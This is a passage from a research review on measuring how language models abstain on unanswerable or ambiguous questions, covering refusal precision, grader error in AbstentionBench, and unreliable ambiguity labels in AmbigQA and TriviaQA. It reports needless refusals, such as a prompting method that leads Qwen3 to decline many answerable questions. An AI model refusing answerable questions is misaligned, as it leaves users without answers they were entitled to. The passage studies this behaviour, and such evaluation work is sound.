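How much needless refusals matter depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 50 of 1,000 questions lack a necessary fact, and Gu and colleagues' results for Qwen3 carry over, the model would rightly decline about 36 questions and needlessly decline about 50 with Judge-Then-Solve, compared with about 33 and 11 with the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision, the share of refusals that were justified, was generally high. But precision can be much higher on a benchmark full of unanswerable questions than in ordinary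 use, so testers should also report the refusal rate on answerable questions.

Graders also make errors. AbstentionBench uses a small language model to decide whether a reply counts as abstaining, and this grader agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. If it misjudged 12% of abstentions and 12% of other replies, a model that abstained on 20% of questions would appear to abstain on 27%. The benchmark also defines abstaining so broadly that "I don't know" earns the same credit as "How much does she weigh?", although only the second reply helps the owner.

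A model's measured accuracy can depend on the grader. Staliūnaitė and colleagues scored the same Llama 3.1 8B answers to AmbigQA with two automatic graders, and one marked 62% correct while the other marked 43%. The stricter grader rejected "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year".

The ambiguity labels are no more reliable. Tang and colleagues found missing and incorrect interpretations in AmbigQA and assembled a corrected set of 100 questions. Their method's advantage in detecting ambiguity was clearer on this set. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions may be ambiguous, although Tomov and colleagues used that dataset as their unambiguous comparison. Researchers who build a test should therefore have several people judge independently whether each question is ambiguous, publish how often they agree, and report results on the disputed questions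 separately.
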